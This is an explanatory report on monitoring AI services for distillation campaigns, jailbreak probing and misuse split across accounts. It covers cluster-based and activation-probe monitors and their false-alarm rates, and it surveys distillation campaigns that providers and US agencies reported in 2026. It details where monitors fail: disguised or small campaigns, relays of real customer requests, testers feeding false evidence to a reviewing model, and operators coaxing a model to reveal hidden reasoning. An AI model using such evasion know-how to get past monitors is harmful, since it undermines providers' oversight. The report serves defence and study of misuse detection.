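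Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

which is 1 when they depart in the same direction, about 0 when their departures are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. A and B score 1. Because the formula ignores the size of each departure, one ordinary user with a single narrow interest has less influence on the result.

The monitor calculates this score for every pair of accounts, then searches for the group with the strongest shared pattern. If every pair in a group of K accounts has an agreement score of c, the pattern's strength is (K − 1) × c, which is an eigenvalue of the table of pairwise scores. Fifty accounts with pairwise scores of 0.1 therefore produce a strength of 4.9, while two accounts with a score of 0.9 produce a strength of 0.9. A large campaign can stand out even if no two of its accounts look closely related.

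Finally, the monitor scores how strongly the group concentrates on a broad topic, giving less weight to groups that send near-duplicates, as a company's scripts often do. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds almost all scores from past weeks. Khilar used whole past weeks so that the threshold would reflect real school classes and company scripts, which create the benign-coordination barrier described earlier.

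#### Tests on real conversations

The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations mentioned earlier. It has no account names, so Khilar treated each anonymised network address as an account. Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from 56 weeks, then fixed its design and ran it once on 17 later weeks not used in development. In each test, 50 adversarial accounts replaced ordinary ones. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each.

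The simplest campaign took its prompts straight from a published set of mathematics questions. The table shows how often three versions of the monitor raised an alarm in the 17 later weeks, with this campaign and with two harmless benchmark runs. The original version also uses the size of each account's departure. The last version scores up to 20 candidate groups instead of one.

| Traffic added to an ordinary week | Original version | Direction only | Direction only, up to 20 groups |
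|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Mathematics campaign, 50 accounts | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run, 10 accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Benchmark run, 3 accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

Tests on individual accounts caught at most 1% of the mathematics campaigns, although Khilar ran those tests only on the earlier weeks. The monitor caught disguised campaigns less often than undisguised ones, and it almost never caught the best-disguised ones.

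It also works much better on campaigns with a narrow subject. In the earlier weeks, the original version caught 93% of mathematics campaigns in one run and 62% of programming campaigns, but only 1% of campaigns that used a broad set of general instructions.

The false-alarm rate is less certain than it appears in the table. Khilar aimed for 1% and got almost twice that, and 17 weeks are too few to measure such a small rate precisely. Even 24 weeks without a false alarm would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%, since a rate that high would still produce no false alarms in 24 weeks about one time in 20. The detection rates are more credible, though, because Khilar fixed the design before the final test. Khilar also wrote down predictions before each experiment and published all 184, including the 74 that failed.

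When the original version raised an alarm in the earlier weeks, at least 94% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. But it flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 15 out of 50. The flagged accounts are a good starting point for a human reviewer, but blocking them would leave most of the campaign's accounts active.

The same agreement scores can extend a provider's existing list of linked accounts. Khilar assumed that payment or device data had linked 15 of the campaign's 50 accounts, then added the 50 accounts that agreed most closely with them. In populations of 2,500 to 10,000, this found 96% to 100% of the campaign. The test assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, which it normally wouldn't, but the result suggests that query analysis is more useful alongside linkage than as a replacement for it.

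#### Small campaigns in large populations

The campaigns in these tests made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts. Khilar found no usable detector when the share was 2.5% or less. This limit is serious because 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. Even the roughly 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first three campaigns combined would be 2.4% of a million.

To see why detection fails, Khilar kept the campaign at 50 accounts and increased the size of the population around it. With a threshold chosen in hindsight to give 1% false alarms, the original version of the monitor caught 80% of campaigns when the campaign made up 5% of accounts, 42% at 2%, 15% at 1% and none at 0.5%. But when Khilar scored the 50 campaign accounts directly, they exceeded the threshold at every population size. The queries still contained the evidence, but the monitor selected other groups because a larger population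 contains more ordinary accounts that resemble each other.

Considering up to 20 groups solved much of this problem in principle. With thresholds set in hindsight, this version caught at least 93% of undisguised campaigns in populations of up to 10,000. But a provider has to set the threshold in advance, and the lowest false-alarm rate Khilar could then achieve in populations of 5,000 to about 7,500 was 5%. At that rate, the monitor caught between 53% and 100% of undisguised campaigns.

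Whether this is unusable depends on how many false alarms a provider will tolerate. A weekly rate of 5% means two or three false alarms a year, which some providers might accept if each led only to a review. But Khilar built these populations from accounts active in different weeks, which breaks up many of the ordinary groups that would form in a single week. A real population of the same size would probably be harder to monitor.

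Splitting the accounts into smaller batches doesn't help either. When each batch contained one campaign account, every detector failed in all 352 tests, because the monitor could no longer process the campaign's accounts together.

#### Benchmark runs that look like distillation

The benchmark runs in the table imitate a team that tests a model on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, from several accounts at once. Companies do this to compare models before buying, and researchers to publish scores. The original version of the monitor flagged these runs about as often as it flagged distillation, in both the earlier weeks and the 17 later ones. The direction-only version flagged runs from three accounts much less often, but flagged every run from ten.

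The original version caught campaigns of questions written by people more often (94%) than campaigns of generated questions (79%), although Khilar had expected it to recognise typical features of computer-generated training data. It detects groups of accounts with an unusual interest in one topic, whatever the reason. It flagged a benchmark that covers many subjects only 2% to 7% of the time.

If there are nine benchmark runs for every distillation campaign, and the monitor flags both equally often, only one in ten of these alarms will involve distillation. Analyzing the topics more closely won't improve this ratio, because a distiller may be sending the same problems. The provider would need other information, such as who the customers are and what they do with the answers.

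### Why the two papers' figures differ

Liu and colleagues report much better results for MMD than Khilar does. Khilar's MMD test on weekly WildChat traffic with 50 adversarial accounts caught 60% of the mathematics campaigns. It also raised false alarms in 11.6% of cases, with a threshold meant to allow 1%.

The main difference is in the ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues split each ordinary dataset at random into two very similar parts, then set the threshold on one and measured false alarms on the other. Real users' interests change from month to month, and in Khilar's data a threshold set once on early weeks produced false alarms in 12% of later weeks.

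Random sampling also breaks up groups of ordinary users. Suppose 30 students ask about the same homework in one week. A provider that draws its calibration batches at random from a year of queries will scatter the students' questions across many batches, and none of them will look like that week. A threshold based on these batches will be too low for the week. Khilar avoids this problem by using whole weeks.

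Calibration doesn't explain the whole gap. Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight to give exactly 1% false alarms, MMD caught 58% of the mathematics campaigns on WildChat, compared with 80% for the original version of Khilar's monitor. Real traffic varies so much from week to week that the variation can hide a campaign as well as cause false alarms.

The two papers also measure the attacker's share differently. Liu and colleagues count queries and test shares down to 5% of a window, whereas Khilar counts accounts and goes below 0.5%. The failure at 2.5% and below is outside the range Liu and colleagues tested, so it doesn't contradict their results.

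Khilar's figures are the better guide of the two to what a provider should expect, but they come from WildChat, a log of consumer chat. API traffic comes largely from software, and businesses' programs may produce more groups of similar accounts than people do. The amount of benign coordination also changes over time. Khilar measured it by comparing the strongest shared pattern in each week with the strongest one left after shuffling the queries among accounts. The real pattern was 1.14 times as strong as the shuffled one in the earlier weeks and 2.22 times as strong in the later ones. A provider would have to repeat this measurement regularly on its own logs.

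### What undetected campaigns gained

A campaign that avoids detection may still fail if training on its queries barely improves the distiller's model. Khilar tested this by training a small student model, SmolLM2-360M (360 million parameters), on the prompts and answers that each campaign would have collected. Before this training, the student solved 3.5% of 400 sampled GSM8K problems. Training on 3,000 queries from the easily detected mathematics campaign raised its score by 10.4 percentage points. The most successful of the campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

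This suggests that disguising queries can make extraction less effective, since queries that look ordinary tend to be less useful for training. Liu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off in an experiment on film reviews. When the attacker chose more ordinary-looking queries, the detection rate at a 5% attacker share fell from 84% to between 70% and 78%, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 76% to 67%.

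The 42% figure is uncertain. A gain of 4.4 points is only about 18 more problems solved out of 400. Given random variation in a sample of that size, the true gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 7 points. Khilar trained this student only twice for each main comparison, with different random seeds, and used answers from existing datasets and chat logs instead of querying a live model.

The result also depends on what the student already knows. A slightly larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics queries and no more from 900, probably because it could already solve such problems and only had to learn how to present the answers. Disguising the queries did not measurably reduce its gain. A laboratory that wants to improve a skill its model already has may therefore need so few queries that no monitor would detect them. One that wants to teach its model something new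 may lose more by disguising its queries, but one small model and one benchmark aren't enough to tell how much more. A relay might avoid this loss altogether, because it can use real customers' requests.

The student keeps what it learned before the campaign was detected. At 1,640 queries a week, the first alarm for the undisguised mathematics campaign typically came at the end of the first week, when the student had already gained 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 it gained from 10,000 queries. A provider that reacts to the first alarm must also accept more false alarms. In the later weeks, about a quarter of 16-week periods without a campaign contained at least one false alarm. Under a stricter rule, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, the original version took three weeks to detect the campaign, and by then the student had gained 12.7 points.

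## Experiments on detecting jailbreak probing and misuse split across accounts

A distiller usually gets the answers it asks for, but someone probing for a jailbreak mostly gets refusals. To detect probing, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a monitor log repeated near-duplicates of refused requests and sudden changes in a session's purpose, for example from general questions to running code. To detect extraction, they suggest watching for bursts of queries and unusually uniform answers.

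Refusals can be strong evidence of probing because ordinary users don't get many. Suppose a model refuses 2% of an ordinary account's requests and 60% of a prober's. In the sequential test described earlier, each refusal multiplies the likelihood ratio by 30, so two in a row bring it to 900, past the threshold of 100. But the second refusal adds little evidence if the user only reworded the first request, which a legitimate user might also do.

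Some probers need only a few requests, and the harmful tasks that Sun and colleagues split up took about four requests each. The MMD detector from the previous section would probably miss such users, since even 20 requests are only 1.3% of a 1,500-query window. Automated searches need far more requests. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) allowed one search program 9,600 requests per forbidden task and a second program 250,000.

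### Remembering earlier queries

The idea of storing a client's queries comes from research on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. Attackers can find one by submitting thousands of slight variations of the same picture. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) proposed storing each account's images and measuring the average distance from every new image to the 50 most similar earlier ones. The service would close the account if this average fell below a threshold, which they set to flag 0.1% of ordinary images arriving in random order.

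Chen and colleagues then ran two existing attacks without modification. Both always succeeded, but one set off an average of 288 detections and the other 6,377, and the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection. Both attacks set off one detection every 51 queries, which is about as fast as possible for a method that needs 50 earlier images. The false-positive rate is less reassuring because it applies to each image, so a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated images would set off one false alarm on average. They accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

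*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compared each image with those from every account, so attackers could not clear their record by opening a new one. The system reduces each image to a short fingerprint, which is nearly identical for nearly identical images. It detected most attacks within two to six queries and flagged over 90% of the queries in all but one type of attack. Chen and colleagues' method flagged fewer than 2%, partly because it clears its memory after each detection. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker kept trying.

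Detectors of this kind still trade missed attacks against false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper limit on the detection rate. The limit falls when the provider allows fewer false positives or when the attacker's queries are less alike. Tests of two detectors on large image datasets showed the same pattern.

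Detection is harder for text than for images. Ordinary users rarely send two almost identical images, but Sabolić and colleagues point out that users of language models often send similar requests. A monitor for language models therefore has to find a group of similar requests and then judge whether the group is harmful.

### A monitor that reads across accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does both, which they describe in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. It handles each new request in four steps:

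1. A language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the conversation into a point in space, as the sentence encoders in the previous section did with queries.
3. The monitor compares this point with the centre of each existing cluster, which can contain conversations from any account. The conversation joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
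4. Each cluster keeps a ranked list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. If their scores add up to enough, or if the new request is suspicious but not quite enough to refuse outright, a language model reads the top entries together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Suppose a standard monitor refuses any request scoring above 0.8, and the stateful monitor reviews a cluster when its five highest scores total at least 2. Five requests in one cluster, each from a different account and scoring 0.45, would all get past the standard monitor. Their scores total 2.25, so the stateful monitor would review the cluster. These numbers are invented to illustrate how weak signals can add up even when no account looks very suspicious.

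#### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks carried out by AI agents. They ran the test five times, with a new sample of benign traffic each time. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The table compares the stateful monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but received only one conversation at a time.

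| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison with 100 benign conversations per harmful one, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. This measure counts a missed campaign as detected at its end, so some of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns. The stateful monitor added negligible delay to about 99% of requests, because it seldom needs the slow step in which a language model reads a whole cluster.

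According to Brown and colleagues, the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly. Its lead is about 6 to 12 percentage points at 10 to 1 and about 11 points at 100 to 1, although the false-positive rates differ. A narrowing would fit Khilar's finding that larger populations contain more ordinary groups that look coordinated. A real provider has far more traffic than this simulation.

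False alarms are also a serious problem at this scale. One of the larger samples had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 benign ones. A false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean refusals in about 400 benign conversations, which is more than all the harmful ones. The ratio of false alarms to harmful conversations would be even higher if real misuse is rarer than one conversation in 100.

#### It also caught ordinary jailbreaks

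Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, knowing exactly how it worked. They made more than 100,000 attempts using 1,159 user IDs and exposed two weaknesses. The monitor sometimes divided a single attack between neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. It also kept ambiguous conversations in memory for too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design to reduce both problems.

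The monitor's developers had built it for tasks split across accounts and were surprised that it also caught standard jailbreaks. Testers reused variants of the same attack, even after switching user IDs, so the reviewing model could compare several versions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then leveled off. The monitor also caught 528 of the 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the reviewing model with false evidence. However, the six testers worked on a fixed set of targets, so they probably repeated themselves more than unrelated attackers would.

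Sabolić and colleagues tested the same design against automated searches for jailbreaks, using 35 forbidden tasks. One search program succeeded on 77% of the tasks and another on 80% against a classifier that judged each request separately. Against the stateful monitor, their success rates fell to 0% and 9%. The monitor had no account information, so it didn't depend on linking accounts. However, these tests contained no benign traffic, and the clusters might not form so cleanly in a real service. Attackers who adapted to the monitor could still succeed, and in some tests they did so on every task.

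In this version, once the reviewing model has judged a cluster harmful, the monitor refuses every later request that falls into that cluster, whoever sends it. A legitimate customer can therefore be refused because of what strangers asked, so a blocked request is very weak evidence against the account that sent it.

### Monitors that judge one conversation at a time

Most monitors in use today judge requests or conversations separately, and some do so very accurately. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. It updates a harm score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. The probe needs little extra computation because the model has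 already computed the activations. With 64 simultaneous users and an extra chip for the probe, it reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%.

Alfano and colleagues divided sessions into chunks, each consisting of a single request, action or explanation. They set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in new sessions, while a large language model that read the text caught 72.7%. When they lowered that limit to 1%, the probe caught 65.0%. A language model had labelled the chunks, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with human experts.

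The probe's memory resets with each conversation, so it can't combine evidence from several accounts. Even within one conversation, it can raise the alarm late or not at all. Of 2,828 sessions that contained harm, the probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful chunk in 1,865 and after that chunk in 795, and it missed 168 entirely.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated sessions. In some sessions, a user had split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. Monitors that judged the AI agent's actions recognised these sessions well, ranking a random harmful one above a random benign one about 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising the alarm at the right time, defined as between the agent's first harmful step and the action that completed the attacker's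 goal.

The benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. The customer in these sessions is a victim, but a provider that banned every account with a harmful session would ban them too.

#### Why a flagged session can't justify a ban

The 5% limit on the probe's false alarms applies to each session, and an account may have hundreds of sessions. If each session of an ordinary account had an independent 5% chance of a flag, 64% of ordinary accounts would have at least one flag after 20 sessions. Most flagged accounts could be legitimate even if the provider checked only one session from each account. The probe catches 94.1% of harmful sessions at this setting, so in the earlier example of 100 adversarial accounts among 100,000, it would flag about 94 adversarial accounts and nearly 5,000 legitimate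 ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged accounts would be adversarial.

The false-positive rate also depends heavily on what the customer does, as the probe's results on benign sessions show.

| Source of benign sessions | Flagged at the 5% setting | Flagged at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% | 0.09% |
| Simulated sessions | 2.48% | 0.21% |
| Real use of deployed models | 6.93% | 1.32% |
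| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% | 3.61% |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | 19.30% | 1.75% |

The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain because it corresponds to only about 11 flagged sessions out of 57. Still, benign work that resembles an attack appears much more likely than ordinary programming to set off the probe.

Requiring several flags before a ban wouldn't solve this, because it reduces errors due to chance but not errors caused by a customer's line of work. Suppose a provider bans any account with three flagged sessions out of 20, and these rates stay the same from session to session. The rule would ban about one ordinary programmer in 5,000, but 77% of customers whose benign work sets off the probe 19.3% of the time.

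Alfano and colleagues propose using the probe as a signal to intervene during a session, for example by steering the model towards a safe reply. If the probe is wrong, the customer loses a reply or has a session interrupted, but keeps the account. A flag could also prompt a closer review of the account.

### Scoring accounts over time

Some recent work looks for evidence that builds up over many requests. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) gives a simple formula for a single conversation. It scores each turn by matching the text against a list of suspicious patterns, such as attempts to bypass a rule. Apart from two bonus terms, the score for the whole conversation is

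highest turn score + ρ × (share of turns with a match) + δ × (kinds of pattern found − 1),

where ρ and δ are weights chosen by the operator. With ρ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, a ten-turn conversation with four matches of two kinds and a highest score of 0.3 gets 0.3 + 0.16 + 0.1 = 0.56. A conversation with 40 matches in 100 turns would get the same score. The sequential test would treat the longer conversation as much stronger evidence, so the formula suits short conversations better than an account's whole history.

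*Magnet* (2026) examines harmful projects that a user completes gradually over many sessions. Monitoring each session separately fails because the goal isn't apparent from any single session. *Magnet* recommends tracking what the user has got the system to produce over time, separately from any judgement of the user's intent. This avoids guessing someone's purpose from harmless-looking requests, but a legitimate expert may also build up a dangerous set of capabilities.

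Both a long-term score and a user's history depend on knowing which requests come from the same user. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) assumes that the provider can link a user's sessions through a stable identifier, such as an account. It notes that an attacker could switch accounts, but that each new account takes effort and may need another payment or verification method, and that frequent switching may look unusual. A history can connect one user's requests on unrelated subjects, and a provider could combine it with Brown and colleagues' clustering to also connect similar requests from different accounts.

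### Telling researchers from attackers

None of these experiments tests whether a monitor can tell a security researcher from an attacker doing the same work. Brown and colleagues used exercises from security competitions and bug-hunting benchmarks as the "harmful" tasks, but didn't argue that a provider should refuse them. Students and professionals also do these exercises legitimately. The benign traffic was mainly general coding and web tasks, so the results show that the monitor can separate attack techniques from ordinary software work, but provide little evidence of how it would treat security researchers.

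Some of the monitor's instructions are meant to protect them. The reviewing model is told not to refuse a request solely because it mentions vulnerabilities, bug bounties or security competitions, and to allow work that is isolated, defensive or educational. But the same instructions warn that the policy can block legitimate defensive work and cause harm through false positives. Alfano and colleagues' labelling policy has the same difficulty, because it counts scanning a network as harmful only when the purpose is malicious. To apply that rule reliably, a provider would need evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the network's owner has authorised the scan.

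## Campaigns that providers and governments have reported

Researchers built the campaigns in these experiments, but providers have also described real ones. The best documented are distillation campaigns that providers blame on Chinese AI companies. Nearly all the figures come from the accusers, who have published little of the data behind them.

### The accusations of early 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three companies had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the accounts broke its rules whatever their purpose. It based the attributions on network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases on reports from other companies that had seen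 the same actors on their own platforms.

Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average across all three campaigns. Its accounts were of several types and reached Claude by different routes, which made it harder to see that they belonged together. DeepSeek's accounts were easier to connect because of their shared payment methods and coordinated timing. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic switched to it within 24 hours. That suggests central control, although a large business that switched models would look the same.

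At about the same time, Google reported a campaign that had sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google called this theft of intellectual property and blamed companies and researchers looking for a competitive edge. The number of requests doesn't show whether they came from one user or thousands.

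OpenAI had also complained to the US Congress about DeepSeek. Just Security quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees "developed code to access U.S. AI models". ASIS International reports that a White House memo in April described campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

### The campaigns of summer 2026

In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about people linked to Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen. The letter reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives a total of over 151 million exchanges for May to July. Anthropic called the campaign the largest distillation attack it had measured.

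Alibaba's system added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

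The two totals for Alibaba are hard to compare. If the traffic in the June letter was spread evenly, about 23 million of the letter's exchanges took place in May or early June. That leaves about 128 million of the larger total for the next eight weeks, or 2.3 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day in the letter. Either daily traffic more than tripled after Anthropic complained to the senators, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

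Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded to Claude some of the questions customers had sent to its Kimi model, and showed them Claude's answers instead. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It also saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The relayed requests were a small part of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July, so other Moonshot accounts may have behaved very differently.

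Anthropic made similar allegations about DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu, which is known outside China as Z.ai. It attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek, which had also been forwarding customers' requests. It said Xiaomi instead sent Claude more than 400,000 requests over 20 days, containing conversations that customers had already had with Xiaomi's own models. Zhipu used 273 accounts over ten days to extract Claude's reasoning and clean it up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in the cleanup stage.

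On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign against its own models in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted what OpenAI calls protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated the model into reproducing this record in readable form. The earliest activity dated from the first week of July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

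OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. Johnson points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons. Anthropic's report describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using much the same technique on Claude, which makes OpenAI's account more plausible. But the technique alone isn't enough to identify the operator, because at least two companies appear to have used it and outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August.

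### What a volume check would catch

To compare these campaigns, divide the number of exchanges by the number of accounts and the number of days. For Moonshot's relay this gives

300,000 ÷ (5,380 × 10) ≈ 6 exchanges per account per day.

For Alibaba, 151 million exchanges over 92 days through 3,500 accounts would average about 470 exchanges per account per day. That assumes the number of active accounts stayed near 3,500 throughout, which Anthropic doesn't say. The peak-day estimate of about 850 exchanges per account doesn't need this assumption, because its exchange and account counts are both from that day.

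| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 850 |
| Alibaba, May to July | over 151 million | 3,500 (assumed) | 92 | about 470 |
| Zhipu, tidying stage | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
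| Moonshot's relay | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's case, 24–25 July | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

Alibaba's accounts may have been heavily used while they were active, despite the low rate in the June letter. The letter counts every account that took part over 45 days, and many may have lasted only a short time before Anthropic banned them. At 470 exchanges a day, an account would reach the letter's average of about 1,150 in two and a half days.

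A provider that reviewed every account sending more than 300 requests a day would notice a typical Alibaba account on the account's first day, along with some software developers whose coding tools send hundreds of requests. To notice a typical account in Moonshot's relay, it would have to lower the limit to about five requests a day, and so review a large share of the people who use the model for daily work. The relay's accounts together sent about 30,000 requests a day, but the provider could see that total only if it already knew the accounts were connected.

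The average relay account sent only about 56 requests in the ten days, and the requests came from real customers, so their content looked ordinary too. A few accounts may have been much busier, and a volume check could still find those.

In OpenAI's case, the content of the requests was unusual enough to make up for their low volume, because few ordinary users try to make a model reproduce its hidden reasoning. If one ordinary request in 100,000 fits this pattern, every campaign request does, and 0.1% of accounts belong to the campaign, then a single match raises the chance that an account belongs to it from 0.1% to about 99%. These numbers are invented, and curious users and security researchers would also match, but the example shows how two prompts can be enough when the request is rare.

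### The government advisory

On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation.

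SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the agencies' advisory as the US government's most detailed public account of such distillation. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot each copied from and the skills each company wanted, but they don't include the account records that would support the list.

Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1 was first released. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have merged several periods into one. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone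 to download and run, so copying from it didn't require access to OpenAI's service. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exact dates and models.

### Which signals exposed the campaigns

The table sorts the signals by how many of the campaigns the providers connect them with.

| Signal | Where providers report it | What it helped to establish |
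|---|---|---|
| A repeated prompt or pattern | February campaigns in general; Alibaba; OpenAI's case | What the accounts were collecting |
| Request metadata | All three campaigns from February | Who was behind the accounts |
| Network addresses and infrastructure | All three campaigns from February | Which accounts belonged together, and to whom |
| Tips from other companies | Some of the February campaigns | Confirmation of the operator |
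| Shared payment methods | DeepSeek in February | A common operator |
| Synchronised timing | DeepSeek in February | A common operator |

This count covers only what providers chose to publish, and they have good reason to keep their most useful signals secret. For example, Anthropic describes the instruction that Alibaba added to each request but doesn't say whether it used that instruction to find the campaign. Shared payment may also matter more often than the table suggests. Alibaba's operators disguised their payments and network addresses, which they would have had little reason to do if nobody checked them.

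When providers named an operator, they relied mainly on linkage. Anthropic used metadata to identify particular people at DeepSeek and Moonshot, since a prompt that asks for detailed reasoning could come from any laboratory. Linkage also revealed the size of the campaigns. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, reports that OpenAI now removes whole networks of connected accounts at once, thousands or even tens of thousands in a week.

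It is less clear whether linkage first drew attention to these campaigns. Anthropic says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in February differed from normal use, and OpenAI's figures count users whose prompts fitted a pattern. The content of the prompts seems to have been enough to raise suspicion when the operators repeated themselves or asked for something that ordinary users don't want. In Moonshot's relay, the requests came from ordinary users, so the provider would probably have needed linkage from the start.

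Some operators also revealed themselves through their other uses of the model. Anthropic reports that SenseTime used Claude to write the software for its distillation project and to monitor training runs, and that Alibaba used it to develop internal systems. A provider can learn far more about an operator from such conversations than from the distillation queries. Another laboratory ran a trial of more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. A provider that monitors refusals could get a warning from such a trial before the main campaign begins.

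### The market in resold access

Many of these campaigns reached Claude through resellers known as transfer stations. Anthropic says that these resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. In February it described one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once. Replacements for banned accounts appeared within hours, according to Just Security. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers, or send requests through aggregators, which offer many models through one connection and hide the user's identity.

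The resellers' other customers vary widely. One was a studio whose dating apps used Claude to impersonate more than 4,700 people. Another reseller account served over a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Most users who hide something from Anthropic may be hiding only their location. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

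A reseller benefits from serving distillers and ordinary customers together because both pay and the ordinary traffic makes the distillation harder to recognise. Some resellers also save the ordinary conversations and sell them as training data, often without telling the customers. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had collected in this way. A laboratory that only buys transcripts does not need an account, so no test of accounts can find it.

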